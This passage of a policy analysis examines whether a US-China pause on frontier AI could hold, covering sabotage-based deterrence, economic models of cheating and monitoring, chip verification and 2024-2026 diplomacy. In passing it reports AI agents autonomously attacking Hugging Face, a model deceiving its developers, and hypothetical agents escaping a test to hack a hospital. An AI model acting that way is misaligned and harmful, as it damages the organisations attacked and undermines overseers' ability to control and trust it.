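| A model breaks into well-defended systems when told to | Rises among people who fear misuse | Rises strongly |
| Agents attack a company without anyone telling them to | Rises strongly | Mixed, because the attack works but control looks weak |
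| A model deceives its own developers | Rises among experts | Falls if commanders think they can't rely on it |
| A rival catches up | Falls for a unilateral pause | Rises |
| Researchers make models reliably obedient | Falls | Rises |

The last row is a problem for people who want to use a pause for safety research. If the research makes systems obey their operators, it removes one of the main reasons a military had for holding back. Those who began the pause because they feared losing control of AI would be satisfied, but one state could still use AI to overpower the others.

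The events of 2026 roughly fit the table. Mythos did what its users told it to, and officials tried to get more of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on their own, and the attack led to Lieu's bill. But fear of losing control did not replace fear of China, which Trump still raised that autumn.

Secrecy also affects whether evidence of a model's power does more to tempt officials or to build public support for restraint. The executive order of 2 June directed security officials to develop a classified process for deciding which models to treat as the most capable. If the strongest evidence comes from classified tests, officials will see what a model could do for them but voters won't, so the temptation to press ahead can grow without any increase in support for restraint. Publishing the results could inform voters, but some results might help a rival build a model with the same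 capabilities.

The two effects probably also last for different lengths of time. Public alarm usually fades after an incident, but a military capability stays valuable until defenders catch up or something better replaces it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

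Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, or endanger every state if it loses control. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, so they threaten to sabotage it, and a government that believes the threat doesn't start. MAIM therefore relies on fear of rivals, which usually works against a pause, to produce restraint.

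*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists threats of increasing severity, from cyberattacks to tampering with the model itself and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that rivals might drift into threatening each other in this way by default. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows both sides down, while a race speeds both up.

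Deterrence differs from the enforcement that some supporters of a treaty want. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The airstrike would enforce a rule that countries had already agreed on, whereas MAIM requires no such rule and each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

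MAIM is politically easier to begin than a pause because no legislature has to vote for it, and intelligence agencies already watch and sometimes sabotage foreign weapons programmes. But a government will risk an attack on a great power only if it already believes that AI could be decisive, so deterrence would probably produce a late halt. Deterrence also requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it.

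MIRI's analysis focuses on the requirement that a rival can observe some level of progress at which an attack would prevent superintelligence from being built. Outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is doing, so this threshold may be vague. A government could then cross it by accident, or its rival could attack a harmless project.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Past sabotage of nuclear programs gives some reason to doubt that sabotage would stop an AI project. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later had many more. An AI developer can keep copies of its model in several places, and its staff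 will remember the methods. The United States and China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not have.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that better defences could also be dangerously destabilising. If large AI projects become hard to hack or secretly sabotage, missile strikes will be the only threat left. Protecting model weights from theft, which both American parties favour, would move the country in that direction. It would also make it harder for Beijing to see what an American laboratory is doing.

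Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage their rivals whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, so it is sensible to make that temptation less dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests measures such as building data centres away from cities, making clear which actions would provoke which response, and using inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary ones.

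The reply is persuasive about the temptation, but it does not show that the resulting threats would be stable. States have sometimes watched a rival build a decisive weapon without attacking. The United States, for example, did not bomb the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, when it alone had the bomb. The proposed remedies also require the two governments to talk and accept some inspection, so a stable version of MAIM would need much of the same trust as a treaty.

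The threat also works only if the rival has time to carry it out. If a project could gain a decisive advantage within a few weeks of the first clear warning, its rival would have to notice, decide and attack in that time. Leaders who doubted they could act that fast might attack earlier, on suspicion alone.

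## How long a mutual pause could hold against secret defection

A voluntary pause also depends on how quickly each side can respond to cheating. If a country that stopped in good faith could detect cheating and restart in time, its rival would gain little by cheating. Several economic models estimate how much time the country would have to do this. Most of their numbers are assumptions, so they can't predict how long a real pause would last, but they show which facts would matter most.

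### How a larger prize changes the game

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) sets up a game between two countries that each choose whether to pause or advance. A country gets a payoff of 1 for surviving and can also gain a prize for strategic control. A country that advances alone takes the whole prize, and if both pause or both advance, each expects half of it. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

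Gan uses a prize of 4. The column for a prize of 1 applies the same formula.

| What the country and its rival do | Country's payoff, prize of 1 | Country's payoff, prize of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| It advances, the rival pauses | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It pauses, the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both advance | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With a prize of 1, a country does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, so the two hardly need a treaty. With a prize of 4, it does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both advance and get 1.0 each, although both would get 2.5 by pausing together.

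On these figures, a country gains by breaking a pause that the other side keeps if the prize exceeds 2. If the prize is between 2 and about 2.7, the betrayed country would still rather stay paused than join a dangerous race, so it couldn't credibly threaten to restart.

Greater danger can have much the same effect as a smaller prize. Suppose the prize stays at 4, but the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone rises from 20% to 35%. Breaking the pause then yields 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from keeping it. Each country would keep the pause if it trusted the other to, but would still race if the other raced. Evidence that even a lone leader could lose control of its AI would therefore make trust the main obstacle to keeping the pause.

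Other models use different payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, if nothing goes wrong, two reckless players expect 68 points for every 59 that two careful players get. Mutual caution is better only when the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores each country on its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this score, a country that pauses alone always loses, but only because the score leaves out the danger.

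### More rivals, and what they know of each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI among any number of teams, with no agreement between them. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is its chance of avoiding disaster.

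If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. The number of teams is n, and μ is how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Enmity, e, runs from 0, for teams that don't care who wins, to 1, for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ at 2 and e at 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
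|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and so does giving them more information. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead, while one with a comfortable lead can be careful. But when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less enmity always reduces the danger. Halving it cuts the risk among five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

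Inspectors would show each side how close the other was, and if the pause then collapsed, the race might be more dangerous than it would have been without inspections. But Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. The number of teams matters too, because a pause between the United States and China is a two-player game only if each government can control its own companies.

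### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan's model begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The leader's capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that time according to the equation

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the leader's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share used for research on stronger models, normally half. Because of the square root, four times as much compute only doubles the pace. But φ(F), the productivity of research with AI of capability F, rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps build its successors. The leader therefore needs about 15 months to get halfway and three for the rest.

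The follower's capability, B, starts six months behind and grows according to a second equation:

dB/dt = own research + δ × (F − B)

The follower's own research also accelerates with compute and capability, but it starts from a much lower level. The rest of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, δ, which Gan sets at 10.6%. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

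If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down. Gan shows this with a simpler model in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from diffusion when the leader halts has slowed to 60% of its original speed when it has closed half the gap, and to 20% just before it catches up. The time it needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. When u is 3.9, this equals 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months.

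The 12 months is an assumption, though. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. The diffusion share would need to be at least 58% if the lead were eight months and 94% if it were four, but nobody has measured the real share.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

Under the agreement, the two countries choose a level of monitoring, pay for it, and then each decide whether to cheat. If one cheats, the other has a limited response window to find out and restart. When the follower cheats, Gan sets this window at the time the follower needs to catch up with the halted leader, minus any time the leader takes to restart. If the leader discovers the breach in time, both countries return to the race and get a payoff of 1.0. If it doesn't, the follower gets 3.2.

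Honest pausing yields 2.5, while cheating yields 1.0 if it is discovered within the window and 3.2 if it isn't. The threat therefore deters cheating as long as the chance of discovery is at least 32%, the point at which cheating also yields 2.5 on average. That requirement is surprisingly low, and a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three if monitoring only just met it. A government that wanted more assurance would have to pay for more monitoring.

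*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the same effect through the odds of winning the race that follows a breach. The first side to defect has roughly an even chance of winning if the other notices quickly, but slow detection could raise that chance greatly. If cooperating is worth 1, winning 2 and losing 0, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.8 with an even chance of winning and 1.44 with a 90% chance.

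Monitoring also has to be worth paying for. Gan measures it by how many times a month, on average, it would expose a cheat, and charges each country 27 times that rate. Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. A pause can therefore hold only if

0.383/w ≤ 1.5/27

where w is the response window in months. The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most that either country would pay for. The 0.383 is the logarithm of 2.2/1.5, which compares what a successful cheat gains over racing with what an honest partner gains. The two sides are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If it is shorter, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

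Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two governments that each expect the other to race will both still race.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The leader stays as far ahead, but a follower that starts a secret programme a year into the pause has four times as much compute as it had when the pause began, so it closes the gap sooner. The honest country then has less time to find the programme and needs more monitoring to have the same 32% chance of finding it in time.

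| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Discoveries per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing yields 1.0, so at month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Cooperation stops being worth it at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. An observer who compared only the two countries' best models would have seen no change.

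In this model, the window shrinks because chips accumulate, so a pause that also stopped the growth of compute would keep it from shrinking. Davidson's alternative to Plan A would nearly stop that growth. A fixed end date also helps, because a cheat gains little if the leader is about to restart.

Gan estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A mutual pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27% if the pause holds for 12 months, 7% if it holds for 24, and 2.3% if it holds for 36. Most of the benefit therefore comes in the first two years, which is roughly as long as the pause might last. But Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country reaches the final level. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it gets there too, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%.

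### What moves the date

Gan varies the conditions of a proposed 36-month pause:

| Change from the main example | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's amount of safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The honest country needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
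| It needs two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

After 31.8 months, the time left in the pause is shorter than the time the follower would need to catch up, so the leader restarts on schedule before cheating can succeed. The pause therefore doesn't break down at that date.

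Matched safety research helps because it makes honest cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive. Gan estimates that it would cut the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6, and the pause can then hold with a response window of 5.44 months. The countries would also have to verify the research, and doing so could cancel the gain if it raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

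A follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. It doesn't slow down as it gets closer, because it doesn't rely on diffusion. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, so a pause could begin even with this follower.

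A country that wants a lasting pause has some reason to keep its rival short of chips, but more reason to guard its own methods. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The open research in Plan A could increase diffusion and so leave less time to respond. An advantage can also make a deal harder to keep, because if the leader expects to do well in a race, the follower gains less from honest pausing and has more reason to cheat.

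Gan's game uses risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but in the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80% risk. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, a country that catches the other cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. Something else, perhaps fear of the technology, would have to deter cheating for the first six months.

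If unrestrained development carries a 25% risk instead, the threat is believable from the first day, but pausing is worth much less. Cooperation then ends almost immediately, though it lasts 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

### When a pause has to begin

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a single leading developer would have to pause. A regulator makes two promises. The monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling, and no stage of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could catch up by then. During the pause the developer moves its research compute to safety, and afterwards it resumes its old path. The pause keeps both promises if it meets three conditions:

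1. The risk has stayed under the ceiling until the pause begins.
2. The newest existing model is safe enough to remain in use during the pause.
3. Within 12 months, researchers learn enough to keep every later model under the ceiling.

To test the third condition, Gan calculates, for each later stage, the factor by which the risk has to fall. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by the useful knowledge gained per month gives how many months of pause that stage requires. The pause must last at least as long as the longest of these.

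The table counts months from when AI fully automates software engineering. It assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, but that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The percentages are Gan's ceilings converted into the chance of catastrophe in one month.

| Ceiling on monthly risk | When a 12-month pause can begin |
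|---|---|
| 4.8% | Never |
| 14% | Months 13.5 to 15.8 |
| 26% | Months 8.5 to 16.7 |
| 39% | Months 0 to 17.2 |

With a 14% ceiling, the regulator has a window of just over two months to begin the pause, after research has become relevant enough to the final models and before the risk exceeds the ceiling. With a 4.8% ceiling, the developer would need a pause of 35.5 months, so it would have to break the deadline or put much more compute into safety after the pause as well. All these ceilings are alarmingly high because Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and places three-quarters of the danger in roughly the last three months.

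A regulator might instead settle for the lowest total risk. In the main example, a 12-month pause at the start does best, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. It still does best if stronger models make safety research three times as productive. That weakens the argument, made by Amodei and others, that pausing is more useful once models are advanced. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also goes out of date, as Belrose said of much early safety work. The best start is then month 9.2, with a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate start. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the best start moves to month 26 and waiting lowers the risk by about six percentage points.

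In most of these examples, a regulator who starts too early therefore loses little, but one who starts too late can make matters worse. In the main example, with safety research at its usual level, after month 15.9 each extra month of delay adds more risk than it removes, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

Neither paper can settle whether a pause in 2026 would help, or whether Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use. Both analyses begin when AI already automates much of its own development, so every pause they compare starts at a late stage of capability.

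Gan's agreement paper gives another reason to prefer the earlier of these late starts. If both countries race, the time the follower would need to catch a halted leader falls from 12 months to as little as 9.9. A pause begun at that point would start with about as much time to respond as an earlier pause would still have after seven months.

Slowing down alone near the end could be worse than not slowing down. In Gan's example, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader raises the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes the leader's researchers use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules delay the leader when capability is highest, which lets a less careful rival catch up. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is far shorter than the 21-month lag in Gan's example, so these figures don't carry over to his proposal. But the result favours spreading a unilateral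 slowdown over the whole period rather than saving it all for the last few months.

### What the models leave out

Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. That cost has a large effect on the results, and at the start of the pause it uses up more than half of what each country gains from cooperating. If the equipment costs less than $10 billion, as supporters of Plan A estimate, that share seems far too high for two rich countries trying to avoid a catastrophe, and a real pause might last longer than his results suggest. But Gan counts only money and other resources. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom he cites, think arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. A government that feared exposing its military secrets could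 refuse inspections even if they were free.

The monitors in the game also never raise a false alarm, and everybody believes their findings. In reality, a country accused of cheating would deny it, and its rival would have to decide whether to restart on doubtful evidence. Compute growth is simplified in the game too: it stays the same whatever the countries agree, although a real pause might discourage investors from buying chips.

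A follower that overtakes the halted leader may still lose the race. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

Neither paper includes domestic politics, such as lobbying by companies or voters growing tired of the pause. Each government in the game is a single decision-maker with fixed aims. But an 18.9-month agreement could easily span an American election, and a new government might value the prize differently.

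The claim that the response window shrinks is more robust than the date of 18.9 months, which depends on values that nobody has measured. The window shrinks whenever a secret programme can use chips that accumulate during the pause.

### What inspectors can detect today

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect inspectors to fail first at finding hidden chips. At a monitored site, inspectors can always switch the power off if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Tracking new chips is easier than finding hidden ones because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

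Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites only and has located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could find more with secret intelligence, but hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

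Countries might also hide chips in undersea data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model, and that earlier work had not seriously investigated how to detect one. To find hidden sites of any kind, Scher and colleagues would rely partly on informants, who could include the technicians who install the cooling. Scher's team considers location tracking through the chips' own software useful only as a supplement.

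A cheat might not need many hidden chips. In Gan's main example, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, yet it catches up with a halted leader in a year because it copies so much. The Plan A estimate of more than a decade for a secret project with 1.5% of the chips doesn't directly conflict with this, because it is the time to gain a decisive advantage, which is much harder than catching up. But the difference is large enough that inspectors would have to watch for stolen models and methods as well as missing chips.

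Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once officials can follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Governments could start tracking chips years before they agree to pause, and every year they put off tracking adds to the number of chips that somebody would later have to find.

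## What the United States and China have agreed and refused

The United States and China would have to lead any mutual pause, but they have not begun to track chips together. Between May 2024 and November 2026 they agreed to talk about AI, to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. None of these agreements limits how powerful a model either country may train, or how soon. The two governments have mostly described their meetings separately, and their accounts often differ on what was agreed.

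### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

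Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, so it is the firmest item in the record. It was also easy to accept, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022 and neither Washington nor Beijing was known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement doesn't cover software that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response, although a leader with only minutes to decide might depend heavily on such software.

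Unofficial contacts continued in October 2025, when a group of American and Chinese specialists on the digital economy recommended that their governments keep discussing AI safety despite major differences, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025).

### Beijing, May 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and thought the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

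Neither government's account of the summit mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Four days after Trump left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Fudan University (2026) welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework. The Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, listed AI, military technology and export controls among the subjects left "outside the room".

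The protocol seems to have made little progress over the summer. In late September, Bessent still described the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as a subject future talks could address.

### Washington, September 2026

The second summit, in Washington, produced the two arrangements that matter most for AI. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries established a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for incidents, with the dialogue's next exchange due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel. CBS News reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

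The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two days later Guo still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason not to assume that Beijing accepts everything Washington announces on its behalf.

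Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI development must always remain under human control. His statement doesn't require a slowdown, and China has not accepted calls for one, but it leaves more room for one than Trump's does. After the summit, Trump again refused to slow development and claimed that the United States led by at least a year.

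### How an incident channel would work

The channel covers only communication between the two governments. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the company would first have to notice and tell its own government, which would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing. Chinese officials would then have to believe the warning and pass it to someone who could disconnect the affected systems.

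Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

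These thresholds would produce very different channels. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a similar Chinese company instead, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have. A low threshold would give both governments practice and some early evidence of danger, but it would make them admit embarrassing failures more often.

The summer's events suggest that slow reporting would be a problem too. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and until then American officials would have had nothing to report. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a serious incident, five times as long as the attack lasted. That may be fast enough for an investigation, but a hotline needs reports within something closer to hours.

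Triolo believes the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. Experience with military hotlines is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel might do better if engineers used it routinely for small incidents, because answering a call would be less of a political gesture.

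### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before the third summit, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, and proposed no limit on what either country could build.

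Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Bessent is right, this goes well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, because most military decisions do not involve nuclear weapons.

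However, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, carried by the Communist Party newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account did not mention military decisions. He had said much the same in September. Xi may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have turned a general sentiment into a specific one.

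Bessent's two phrases also set different standards. The first covers every military decision and the second only major ones, which he did not define. Being "involved" could mean choosing a target or taking two seconds to approve one that software has chosen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. He feared that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A week after the interview, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

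| Commitment | Who has confirmed it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments | Very little, because command systems are secret |
| A government dialogue on AI, 2026 | Both, under different names | Whether officials meet, and who attends |
| An incident channel, 2026 | Both governments | Whether it exists and has staff, but not whether a government withholds a warning |
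| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as something he expected | Only what the two sides publish |
| Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | Very little, even if there were a text |

A country could keep all five commitments while training models as fast as its chips allowed. The commitments might still help prevent an accidental war, which is a separate and worthwhile aim.

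### The chip rule and China's reply

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. The United States already restricted the sale of its best chips to China, but a Chinese company could still train models on them in a Malaysian data centre, for example. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies this as the rule's main target.

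A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to each data centre or group of linked ones. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though American companies that file reports are exempt.

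The limit leaves Chinese companies with a fair amount of computing power. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days, and that is the most the treaty would allow for any training run. The same chips could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. A Chinese company could also rent chips at several unlinked sites, though it would struggle to combine them for one large run. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using rented American chips to train models much larger than DeepSeek-R1.

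The Commerce Department announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The Treasury, Bessent's department, helped write the rule while he was preparing the dialogue. He probably saw no contradiction, since he thinks America's lead makes Beijing willing to talk. He also told CNBC that staying ahead was the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models.

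China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. China has strong options. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and China could also restrict rare earths again. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in the article, thinks Beijing should hold off on rare earths because restricting them would destroy the trade truce. Xi responded in Shenzhen with exceptional hospitality and greeted Trump at the airport.

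The chip rule could both help and hinder a future pause. Data centres will have to record who their customers and owners are, which inspectors would want to know. By making it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, the rule could also give the United States longer to detect cheating during a pause, as in Gan's model. But it encourages those companies to use Chinese chips, which foreign inspectors could trace only with Beijing's help. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy because they were trying to build up their own suppliers. Washington is also imposing the rule on China without offering anything in return, which gives Chinese leaders another reason to suspect that a proposed limit on AI is really an attempt to hold them back.

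### Why each side might stop, and why it doesn't

The United States and China share some reasons for restraint. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in either country can attack computers in the other, and neither government wants AI to help terrorists build a biological weapon. China's leaders also have reason to worry that a system nobody controls could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

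Both governments also expect to gain a great deal from continuing to develop AI. China wants AI to raise productivity while its workforce shrinks, and in August 2025 its government set a target for AI agents and devices to be in very wide use by 2030. In the United States, AI companies account for much of the growth in investment. Both militaries want AI to help them make faster and better decisions. Each government can also justify continuing on the grounds that the other would not really stop.

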